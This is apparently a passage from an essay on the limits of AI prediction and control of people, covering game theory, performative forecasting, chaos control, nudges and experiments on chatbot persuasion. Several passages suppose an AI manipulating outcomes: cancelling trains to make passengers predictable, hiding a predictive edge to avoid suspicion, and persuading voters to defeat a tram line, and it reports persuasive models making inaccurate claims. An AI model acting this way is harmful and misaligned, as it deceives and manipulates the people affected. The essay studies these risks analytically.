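Li and Huang's own program counts the opponent's actions and assumes the smallest departure from equilibrium that fits the data. Before using a new strategy, it calculates exactly how much that strategy could lose on average to the best possible opponent, and rejects the strategy if the loss exceeds a fixed limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit but can't push its expected loss over the limit. In tests covering 36,000 hands, the program never exceeded the limit, while a simpler method that used the same data to mix equilibrium play with full exploitation exceeded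 it almost fourteenfold.

This check requires the complete game tree, which Li and Huang could search because their games were small. An AI dealing with a city has no such tree, so it can't calculate the worst that people could do if its model of them were wrong.

A player can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes an earlier conjecture that this was impossible, and how Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to do it. Their programs wait for "gifts", which are mistakes that reduce the opponent's expected result even against equilibrium play, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker. A program can then risk what it has gained to exploit the opponent further. Matching pennies has no gifts, since every choice does equally well against a fair coin.

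### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs rationally. They proved that the players' predictions eventually come arbitrarily close to the truth if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to everything that has a real chance of happening.

That condition is hard to meet. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied a version of matching pennies in which each player's payoffs differ from the usual ones by small random amounts that only that player knows. A rational player tosses a coin only when both choices look exactly equal. With these payoffs that almost never happens, so rational players nearly always make a definite choice. If the dodger learns to predict the inspector and goes to the other gate, an inspector who has learned to predict the dodger goes there too, and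 the dodger's prediction is wrong. Foster and Young proved that, whatever learning method the players use, at least one player's forecasts will be substantially wrong a good part of the time.

John Nachbar found a related problem in 1997 and extended the result in 2005. Roughly, if two players each allow for a similar and wide enough range of strategies by the other, the best reply to those beliefs is a strategy the other has not allowed for.

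Both results concern fully rational players who are trying to predict each other, so they would apply more naturally to two superintelligences than to a superintelligence and Ben. If the AI can work out how Ben thinks but Ben can't work out how the AI thinks, the loop of mutual prediction that makes prediction fail doesn't start.

### Inferring goals

An AI could also try to work out a person's goal. If Ben buys cardboard boxes and hires a van, he is probably moving house, which makes dozens of his later actions easier to predict. Programs for *plan recognition* do this by comparing what a person has done with a library of possible plans. Someone has to write the library, and the number of combinations of plans that fit the same actions can grow exponentially. Albrecht and Stone also note that most of these programs assume people don't know they are being watched. Someone who did know could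 mislead the program by buying boxes with no plan to move.

An AI can't work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, because people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of goals and errors. Ben might drive because he likes driving and chooses well, or because he hates it and always picks what he likes least. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since some absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one. The AI therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour, for example that they rarely try to make themselves miserable.

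This ambiguity hardly affects predictions of tomorrow's commute but, as with the fare cut, it matters if the AI tries to change what Ben does.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, showed that predictions about new situations can fail even when the observer knows the goal and the agent makes no mistakes. They had AI agents in mind, and one of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each works on its current patients. For every five patients, the numbers helped by each treatment are:

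| Patients' blood pressure | Helped by treatment 0 | Helped by treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (2 patients) | 1 | 2 |
| Poor (3 patients) | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose all five patients also take a drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the three patients in the second row respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. If the AI believes that treatment 1 would help two of them and treatment 0 none, it will choose treatment 1, which it expects to help four of the five patients, compared with one for treatment 0. If it believes that treatment 0 would help all three and treatment 1 none, it will choose treatment 0, which it expects to help four, compared with two for treatment 1. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has learned and done, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

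Bellot and colleagues calculated when an observer can rule out a choice. In this simple case, let *q* be the share of past patients who already had good blood pressure, and *g* the difference between the two treatments' success rates among those patients. The observer can be sure that the AI won't choose the treatment that did worse among them only if *qg* > 1 − *q*. Here *q* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.5, so *qg* is 0.2 and 1 − *q* is 0.6, and the observer can't be sure. With the same *g*, more than two thirds of past patients would need to have had good blood pressure.

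The same problem arises in predicting what Ben would do if the railway closed, though an AI could also study people whose railway had closed.

### Ismail's impossibility theorem

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, claims to prove that under certain conditions a superhuman AI can't exist at all. The theorem concerns a machine that plays games against a representative human, and it has four assumptions:

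1. The machine is superhuman. It outperforms the human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average.
2. The human is rational and always picks the best reply to the machine's strategy.
3. The human can consult the machine's strategy at any point in the game.
4. The human is strategically unpredictable, so the machine can't predict what they will do.

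According to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), any three of these can be true together, but not all four.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. In one version, whoever stops on turn *t* gets *t* + 1 points and the other player gets *t* − 1, so both can earn more by waiting. If the machine plans to stop on turn 9, it would get 10 points and the human 8. But a human who has read the plan would stop on turn 8 and get 9 points, and the machine would get 7. A machine that predicted this would stop on turn 7, a human who predicted that would stop on turn 6, and so on back to turn 1, where the first player stops with 2 points and the other gets nothing.

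If the machine nearly always stops on the first turn, it performs below average, earning far less than people do in experiments, where they usually continue for a while in long games of this kind. If it continues often enough to avoid this, the human who can read its strategy stops just before it does and outperforms it.

The logic is sound, but the definition of "superhuman" is very strict. A machine that beats everyone at everything else but loses the centipede game by 9 points to 7 doesn't qualify. A machine can also be outperformed and still do well, since 7 points is much better than the 2 it would have got by stopping at once.

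The theorem also gives no evidence that people are unpredictable to an AI, because its fourth assumption is that they are. Ismail originally called this assumption "Freedom of the Mind" and explained that it bars the machine from digitally cloning the human's brain. He renamed it "Strategic Unpredictability" in the version published as *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (2024).

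The third assumption decides the result in the centipede game, because it makes the human the one who predicts. In a zero-sum game, predicting would not help against a machine that played an equilibrium strategy, because by the minimax theorem the machine could reveal its probabilities without losing anything. Ismail treats access as something that policy could provide, and recommends making AI research widely available. But companies often keep their models' parameters secret, and someone who had them would still need enough computers to run a copy of the AI and keep up with the game. Without access, the human has to guess when the machine will stop, and Ismail acknowledges that the machine may then be superhuman.

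## Can a prediction hold once people know about it?

In the centipede game, the human wins by reading the machine's plan. People can similarly prove a forecast of their actions wrong if they learn of it in time to act differently.

Suppose Ben sees the AI's prediction of how he will travel and always does the opposite. If it predicts "drive", he takes the train, and if it predicts "train", he drives. More data or a faster computer won't help the AI, because these are the only two predictions it can announce and either would be wrong.

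A secret forecast can still be correct. The AI could announce that Ben will drive but write "train" in a sealed envelope, and the sealed forecast would be correct. Ben doesn't need free will to defy the announced forecast, since a very short program can do the same by printing 1 whenever it reads 0, and 0 whenever it reads 1.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern made the problem famous in 1928 with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes flees London on a train to Dover that also stops at Canterbury, and his enemy Moriarty chases him on a special train. Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty speed past. Morgenstern asked what would happen if both men had perfect foresight. Moriarty would choose the same station as Holmes, but Holmes would choose a different one from Moriarty, so no pair of choices would suit both men. *Wrestling with Complexity* (2013), a chapter on Morgenstern's early work,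 opens with his conclusion that "from so much thinking, there would have come no action". Both men can avoid this problem by choosing at random, but then neither has perfect foresight.

### Public forecasts about crowds

Forecasts about groups can also change what happens. In an example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), officials act on a forecast that a disease will spread, and their action makes the forecast look wrong. A forecast can also come true because people believe it. If customers hear a prediction that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

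Morgenstern thought accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people react to them. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani argued that a public forecast can still be accurate when people react to it, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls that year.

Suppose a city is voting on a new tram line, and a pollster's forecast affects the result. If the pollster announces that a share *p* will vote yes, the share that does is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 40% leads to a 50% yes vote, and a forecast of 80% leads to 70%. But a forecast of 60% comes true, because *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p* when *p* = 0.6.

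A forecast that stays correct after it is announced exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. Let *R*(*p*) be the share that votes yes after the pollster announces *p*. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the gap *R*(*p*) − *p* starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because the gap changes continuously, it must be zero for some *p* from 0% to 100%. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

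The argument works even if people tend to defy forecasts. If the share voting yes is 0.9 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the announced share, announcing 60% is again correct. A crowd can therefore be predictable even after it hears the forecast, when one contrary person isn't. Ben either drives or doesn't, so his response has to jump, but if a million people change their minds at different points, the total can change almost smoothly.

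Sometimes the total jumps too. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, pointed out that this could easily happen at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 4% of all voters will desert her if a poll shows her winning. She gets 48% if the pollster announces anything above 50%, and 52% otherwise, so every forecast is wrong. If only 1% would desert her, though, the pollster could correctly announce 51%.

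Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how far people will believe it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If people respond only half as strongly to the tram poll, the share voting yes is 0.3 + 0.25*p*, so a pollster who announces 60% gets 45%. The correct announcement would have been 40%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

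### Calibrated forecasts of a contrary person

The AI can partly get around the jumps by using probabilities. Suppose Ben drives whenever the AI announces a chance of driving below 50%, and takes the train otherwise. No single announcement is right, but if the AI tosses a coin each morning to decide between announcing 49% and 51%, Ben drives on about half the mornings, and both forecasts are close to his overall rate of driving.

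Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can achieve this kind of calibration no matter how abruptly people respond. The forecaster doesn't need to know *R* in advance because it can learn from experience. After *n* observations, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The algorithms Perdomo works through in detail guarantee calibration only on tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. The forecasts would fail a test that looked only at the mornings when the AI announced 49%, because Ben drove on every one of them. A forecast of about 50% also doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether Ben will drive today.

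### Can a contrary person defeat a secret forecast?

Scriven also thought that some people would be unpredictable even if nobody announced a prediction. Suppose Ben wants above all to prove the AI's forecast wrong, knows everything the AI knows about him and can do the same calculations. He works out what the AI will predict and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the AI's information implies either a false forecast or none, so the AI couldn't derive a correct one even in secret.

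In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that both sides could finish their calculations. To predict Ben, the AI has to work out the result of his calculation, which includes working out the result of the AI's own. If each side needs more computing steps than the other to finish, they can't both finish. For example, an AI with two million steps can predict Ben if his computer can do one million, but if his computer can do three million, he can predict the AI and escape.

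Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any given predictor, someone could evade it, but they denied that anyone could evade every predictor. Giving Ben unlimited time doesn't help, because a predictor with unlimited time would keep calculating too, and neither would ever finish.

If they are right, the side with more computing power wins, so a superintelligence would have the advantage over Ben. He also fails Scriven's other condition, since he doesn't know what the AI knows about him. A second AI working for Ben might meet both conditions, but he would have to trust it to make decisions about his commute.

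Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argued in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that computing power doesn't help a predictor that must reveal its forecast at a fixed time before Ben acts. Ben only has to read the forecast and do the opposite, so even the simplest machine could prove wrong a predictor with unlimited computing power.

This can happen in a fully deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that follows, including what the AI will announce and what Ben will do. Nothing guarantees that the two will match. Suppose the AI announces "drive" whenever it can't find a forecast that would stay correct once announced. An observer outside the universe, like Laplace's calculator, could correctly predict both that the AI will announce "drive" and that Ben will take the train. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, acknowledges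 that the AI could also hold the correct forecast in its memory, but it couldn't reveal that forecast without making it false.

So determinism doesn't imply that a predictor inside the universe can announce every future event correctly, but this doesn't mean such predictors usually fail. Rummens and Cuypers point out that astronomers can safely ignore the gravitational pull that their own calculations exert on Jupiter. Forecasts about people can work the same way if the forecasting has almost no effect on what those people do.

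### What Wolpert proved

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) found a more general limit on any device that is part of the universe it predicts. For every such device, there is at least one yes-or-no question it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. The simplest example is "Will your answer to this question be no?" Answering yes is wrong because the device didn't answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did.

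Two machines also can't both be guaranteed to answer every question about each other correctly, assuming that people can choose each machine's question independently. Suppose someone asks machine A, "Will B answer yes?" and asks machine B, "Will A answer no?" If A answers yes and is right, then B answers yes, wrongly predicting that A will answer no. If A answers no and is right, then B answers no, wrongly predicting that A won't answer no. At least one machine must be wrong, however fast they are and whether or not the universe is deterministic.

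Wolpert proved similar limits on control. No device can control every fact about a universe that contains it, because some of those facts concern the device itself.

Taken literally, these results rule out an AI that can predict or control everything. But they don't show that an AI can't predict Ben's commute, or that it will often be wrong about people. An AI could answer every question anyone ever asks about human behaviour and still be unable to answer a question about its own next answer. The theorem matters more when two superintelligences try to predict each other, because it shows that they can't both do so perfectly.

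### Forecasts that make people more predictable

A forecast can change what people do even if they never see it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such forecasts *performative* and distinguish two ways in which a forecasting model can be good:

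- A model is *stable* if no other model would have predicted better, given the outcomes that followed from using this one.
- A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest average error when each possible model is judged on the outcomes that would follow from using it.

To see the difference, suppose Ben is now slightly suggestible instead of contrary. If the AI announces a chance *p* that he will drive, his actual chance is 0.6 + 0.2*p*. This example is adapted from the paper, with numbers added. As before, the expected Brier score is the forecaster's squared error plus the remaining uncertainty, and lower is better.

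| Announced chance | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.216 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The honest forecast is 75%, and it stays correct after the AI announces it. But the AI gets its best score by announcing 83%, which is too high. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly less accurate but pushes Ben's actual chance further from 50%, leaving less uncertainty about the outcome. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains this as two separate rewards, one for accuracy and one for making the outcome more predictable.

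The second reward can be much larger. Suppose Ben is so suggestible that his chance of driving is whatever the AI announces. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but announcing 50% gives a score of 0.25, the worst available, while announcing 100% gives zero, the best. Perdomo used the same kind of case to show that a calibrated forecast can be the least accurate one available.

An AI rewarded for accuracy has a reason to make people easier to predict. It might do this through its forecasts or through anything else it controls. For example, an AI that was rewarded for predicting commutes and also ran the trains could cancel a train and correctly predict that its regular passengers won't take it.

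Whether an AI acts on this incentive depends partly on its training. If developers retrain a model only on the latest outcomes, they are looking for a stable model, because each round treats those outcomes as given. To find the optimal model, the AI has to learn what would have happened after a different forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that it generally can't learn this from data gathered under one model. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe a training method that leads to honest forecasts by, in effect, ignoring any gain from influencing the outcome.

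Retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose people avoid the main road when they expect traffic, so that if a forecaster announces that a share *p* will take it, a share 1.1 − 1.2*p* does. The correct forecast is 50%. A forecaster who starts at 60% and then always announces the previous day's result will announce 38%, 64%, 33% and 71%, moving further from 50% each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining does converge if people's responses are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

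A forecaster who announces the average of all past results does much better here, with 60%, 38%, 51% and 50.3%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that any learning method converges to stability if its average error eventually gets as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The stable result may be a random mixture of models.

### Acting on a secret forecast

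An AI can use its forecasts without publishing them. If it keeps them secret and Ben can't work them out, the contradiction *P* = not-*P* never arises, and the only limits on its forecasts are the obstacles from earlier sections, such as missing data, chaos and coin tosses.

Acting on a forecast can reveal it to the person it is about. Scriven's example is an insurer that refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another crash, and may prove the forecast wrong by driving more carefully. Rummens adds that even using a forecast secretly involves dealing with the person, who may discover the forecast that way.

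Suppose the ticket inspector can secretly predict which gate the fare dodger will use. If the inspector is at the right gate ten mornings in a row, the dodger will suspect something, because a guesser would manage this only one time in 1,024. The dodger can then start choosing gates by tossing a coin, which works even if they don't know how the inspector predicted their choices. To avoid suspicion, the inspector could deliberately catch the dodger only 60% of the time. It would then take about 100 mornings for the record to look suspicious, but the inspector would gain only 0.2 points a morning instead of 1. Scriven advised anyone with such an advantage to save it until the stakes are very high. In the Second World War, when the British located an enemy convoy by reading coded messages, they often sent a reconnaissance plane over it so that the enemy would think the plane had found it.

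The AI also has to allow for the effects of its own actions. If it predicts a crowd on the 7:42 train and adds a carriage, the extra space may attract more passengers. This makes prediction harder but doesn't create a paradox. The AI can predict that 600 people will come if it does nothing and 650 if it adds the carriage, then choose whether to add it. Each forecast can be correct as long as people respond to the carriage and not to the forecast behind it.

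Secrecy protects a predictor best when the predictor acts only once and people can't respond in time. If the AI predicts a protest on a road and lowers the barriers before dawn, the protesters will learn of the forecast when they arrive, too late to use the road to prove it wrong.

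## Can an agent steer people it cannot predict?

The AI that lowers barriers ahead of a protest needs a forecast, but a thermostat can keep a room at 20°C with almost none. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if too warm, then measures again. If somebody opens a window, the heating comes on, although the thermostat has no information about windows, the weather or the people in the house.

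*Feedback control* means steering a system by measuring the result of each action and correcting course. It doesn't require forecasting the whole course, so it can work even on a system that nobody can forecast far ahead.

### Holding a chaotic system still

The chaotic rule from earlier squares *x* and subtracts 1.9. Nobody can forecast *x* for long, but the rule leaves one value in its normal range unchanged, called a fixed point. If *x* is −0.966, its square is 0.934, and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.966 again.

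It is an unstable one. If *x* is off by a small deviation *d*, the next value is

(−0.966 + *d*)² − 1.9 = −0.966 − 1.93*d* + *d*².

The deviation nearly doubles and switches sides. Starting from 0.01, it exceeds 0.5 after six steps.

Suppose a controller measures *d* at each step and adds 1.93*d* to the result. This cancels the middle term and leaves only *d*². A deviation of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, then 0.00000001. The first correction is only about 0.02, and later ones are far smaller.

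The system doesn't have to start near the fixed point. The controller can wait, because the system will eventually wander close, usually within a few hundred steps. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed this approach in 1990. In the same year, William Ditto and colleagues used it to steady a metal ribbon that was swaying chaotically in a magnetic field, even though they didn't have equations for the ribbon's motion.

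The controller can tolerate small measurement errors. If its reading of *d* is off by 0.001, the correction leaves a deviation of about 0.002, which stays near that size for as long as the controller keeps working. A forecaster with the same reading could predict *x* for only about 12 steps.

In the example, the controller can hold *x* in place indefinitely by predicting one step at a time from fresh measurements. It does have to predict how a deviation will change over the next step, or it would push the wrong way. One reader, commenting on Heninger and Johnson's essay, claimed that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. This is right that control requires some prediction, but wrong that the agent must predict as far ahead as it controls.

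Feedback control fails if the measurements are too far apart. If the controller acts only on every tenth step, a measurement error of 0.001 grows to about 0.7 before the next correction, and small pushes can no longer bring *x* back. The controller also needs continuous access because, as another reader of the essay pointed out, it loses control of a chaotic system once its connection drops.

The size of the push needed also depends on the target. Small pushes can hold *x* at −0.966 because the rule leaves that value unchanged. To hold *x* at 0.5, the controller would have to add 2.15 at every step, which is more than half the system's range.

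Finally, the system must not push back too hard. Suppose an opponent adds a push of up to 0.02 after every correction. The deviation can then be 0.02 at each step, so the controller has to cancel almost twice that, or 0.039. If the controller's largest push is smaller than this, the opponent can drive *x* away. An opponent about half as strong as the controller can do this without being clever, as long as it is quick. People can be this kind of opponent, since they have their own aims and may notice that something is pushing them.

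### How many responses does a controller need?

A controller also needs enough different responses. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this requirement in 1956 as the *law of requisite variety*, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose four different faults can affect the 7:42 train, and the signaller has two possible responses:

| Fault | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
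| 1 | On time | 10 minutes late |
| 2 | 10 minutes late | On time |
| 3 | 20 minutes late | Cancelled |
| 4 | Cancelled | 20 minutes late |

The signaller can use A for faults 1 and 3 and B for faults 2 and 4. The train is then either on time or 20 minutes late. No plan leaves fewer than two possible outcomes, because the signaller must use one of the two responses for at least two faults, and a response never gives the same outcome for two different faults. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses of this kind leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes.

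An AI might want to dictate exactly which of a million commuters drive and which take the train. The disturbances are then the possible lists of what each commuter would choose if left alone, and there are 2^1,000,000 of them. If the same response to two different lists always produces two different outcomes, the AI needs at least 2^1,000,000 responses, one for each list. It can get exactly that many by sending each commuter one of two messages.

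One yes-or-no instruction for each of 8 billion people takes up only a gigabyte, which fits on a phone. Ashby's law therefore doesn't rule out controlling everyone. The hard part is finding the instruction that will work on each person.

The law also applies only when different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. It doesn't apply to the barriers, since that one response is enough to leave the road empty whatever people had planned.

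Ashby and Roger Conant published a second famous result in 1970, in a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If the title were literally true, an AI could control people only by modelling them.

Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest good controller always gives the same response to the same state, and they called this matching of responses to states a model. They assumed that the controller can see the state of the system, and they counted it as good if it makes the outcome as uniform as possible. For the barriers, the model has a single entry, "lower the barriers", which contains no information about Ana or Ben.

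In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth similarly argued that the theorem shows little more than that a good controller avoids needless randomness. He proved a stronger version for a controller that has to store what it has learned before it finds out which goal to pursue. Such a controller needs a full model to be ready for every possible goal. An AI with one fixed goal may need hardly any model of people, depending on the goal.

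### Changing the options

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into the city centre, and the number of crossings fell by about 20%. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended that summer, and it fell again when the city made the charge permanent in 2007. Officials didn't have to predict which drivers would stay away, or persuade any of them.

Singapore adjusts a charge like this using feedback. Officials review traffic speeds, then raise the charge on roads where traffic is too slow or lower it where traffic is moving freely. They aim for 45 to 65 kilometres an hour on expressways. They don't need to predict accurately how drivers will respond to a new price, because they can try it, measure the speeds and adjust it at the next review.

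Changing what happens when people do nothing can have an even larger effect. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 on a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. 86% of them participated, compared with 49% of similar employees hired earlier, who had to sign up. The long-run effect on savings may be much smaller, since James Choi and colleagues found in 2024 that many people later stop contributing, change jobs or withdraw the money.

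These methods require power over people's options, such as the authority to charge drivers or to set a company's pension rules. An AI without that power has to influence how people choose among their existing options.

### Steering choices in a laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face meant their choice had earned a cent. Before each choice, a program secretly decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make the person prefer one square, the target. But it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it couldn't just make the target pay more often.

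The program needed far too much practice to learn on real people, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate 484 people who had done a version of the task without the program. The program then practised on this network. In the real experiment, the network tracked each person's choices, and the program used this to decide where to put the next rewards.

The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with about 50% if the program had had no effect. In simulations, the program's main strategy was to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to pick it and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was likely to miss them.

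This required only rough predictions. If someone has an 80% chance of picking the target, they will probably not see a reward placed on the other square. If they do pick the other square, the program can reward the target more often for a while to bring them back. But the program did need to practise on a model of the kind of chooser it would steer. A program that had practised on a standard learning algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58% of the time.

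In the second task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and do nothing for a rare one. The program controlled only the order of the symbols and got no feedback about what people did. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials, or less than one extra error per hundred trials.

The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some of it to the program. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the program decided how much to return. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, returned a lot at first to build trust, then less, and nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalise the players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than the first.

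These experiments were short sessions with paid volunteers and tiny stakes, and Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test whether any preference lasted beyond the session. The programs also had unusual control over what people experienced. In the first task, the program decided the result of every choice. Nobody has that much control over Ben's day, though an app that chooses what he sees next has some.

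### Nudges at scale

A *nudge* changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Reminder letters are a common example. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large US government teams. Nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

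A typical government nudge changed the behavior of one or two people in a hundred. People didn't have to agree to a conversation to be nudged, and nudging one more person cost almost nothing. Many of the trials measured a single act, such as getting vaccinated, so they provide little evidence about lasting habits.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. In the 2020 version of their paper, they calculated that the median journal trial could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points. In a trial of that size, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, an estimate can reach that threshold only by luck, and it will then be at least three times the true effect. Publishing mainly the significant results therefore makes nudges look much more powerful than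 they are.

Forecasters seem to have believed the results published in journals. Their median forecast for the government trials was an effect of 4 points, while people who ran nudges for a living expected about 2.

Experts also struggled to predict which nudges would work in a much larger test of exercise habits. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of a US gym chain. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed the programmes. About 45% of them significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most effective programme gave members a small bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Its 27% increase was probably partly due to luck, because it was the best of 54 results.

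Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would do best. But someone who can run all 54 and keep the most effective one doesn't need to predict which it will be, and an AI with a billion users could test far more than 54. However, only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can respond to Ben's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. They moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the AI's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination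 of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some also used details such as age and political party, but this personalisation added only about 0.4 points to their persuasive effect. The best of eight strategies was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, or claims that sounded like them. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

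Information about the person may still be useful, since even the models without personal details could read every reply. In one of the experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. That advantage may come partly from feedback and partly from having more time to present arguments.

A shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so we can't tell from it how many people changed sides. Actions are easier to count. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the first experiment, about 13 more people in every hundred signed after talking to a persuasive AI than after a neutral chat. In the second, about 20 more did.

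The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. The versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, but a version's effect on opinions is clearly a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

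*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that professional persuaders and competitive debaters were less persuasive than AI. Participants discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Some returned later, after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

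| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of them would have changed their answer anyway.

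The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. So it probably didn't win by understanding each person unusually well.

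In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised an extra £21 per hundred people, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised an extra £7. Only about six more people per hundred gave anything with the AI than with the canvassers, and most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts.

### How long does persuasion last?

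In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The comparison with expert persuaders had a longer follow-up, in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the people who took part again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

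One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested that if an AI must keep intervening to control someone, a retreat in nature might be enough to clear that person's mind. The follow-up results give this some support, at least for a single short conversation about policy.

An AI that talks to someone regularly could renew the effect as it fades. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 13 points and 40% of the total effect remains by the next one. The effect would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 just before. This is only an illustration, because repeated arguments may become less persuasive or make people suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

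Participants in all of these persuasion experiments had also agreed to take part and were paid. The researchers think that getting people to pay attention could be the main obstacle outside a survey. That seems right for a campaign that has to approach strangers, but it is less of an obstacle for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already talk to every week, sometimes about politics.

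### Winning a close vote

Suppose a million people are about to vote on a tram line, with 505,000 in favor and 495,000 against. An AI that wants to stop the line talks to 101,000 of the line's supporters, a fifth of the total, and 6% of them switch sides. The tram line loses by 501,060 votes to 498,940.

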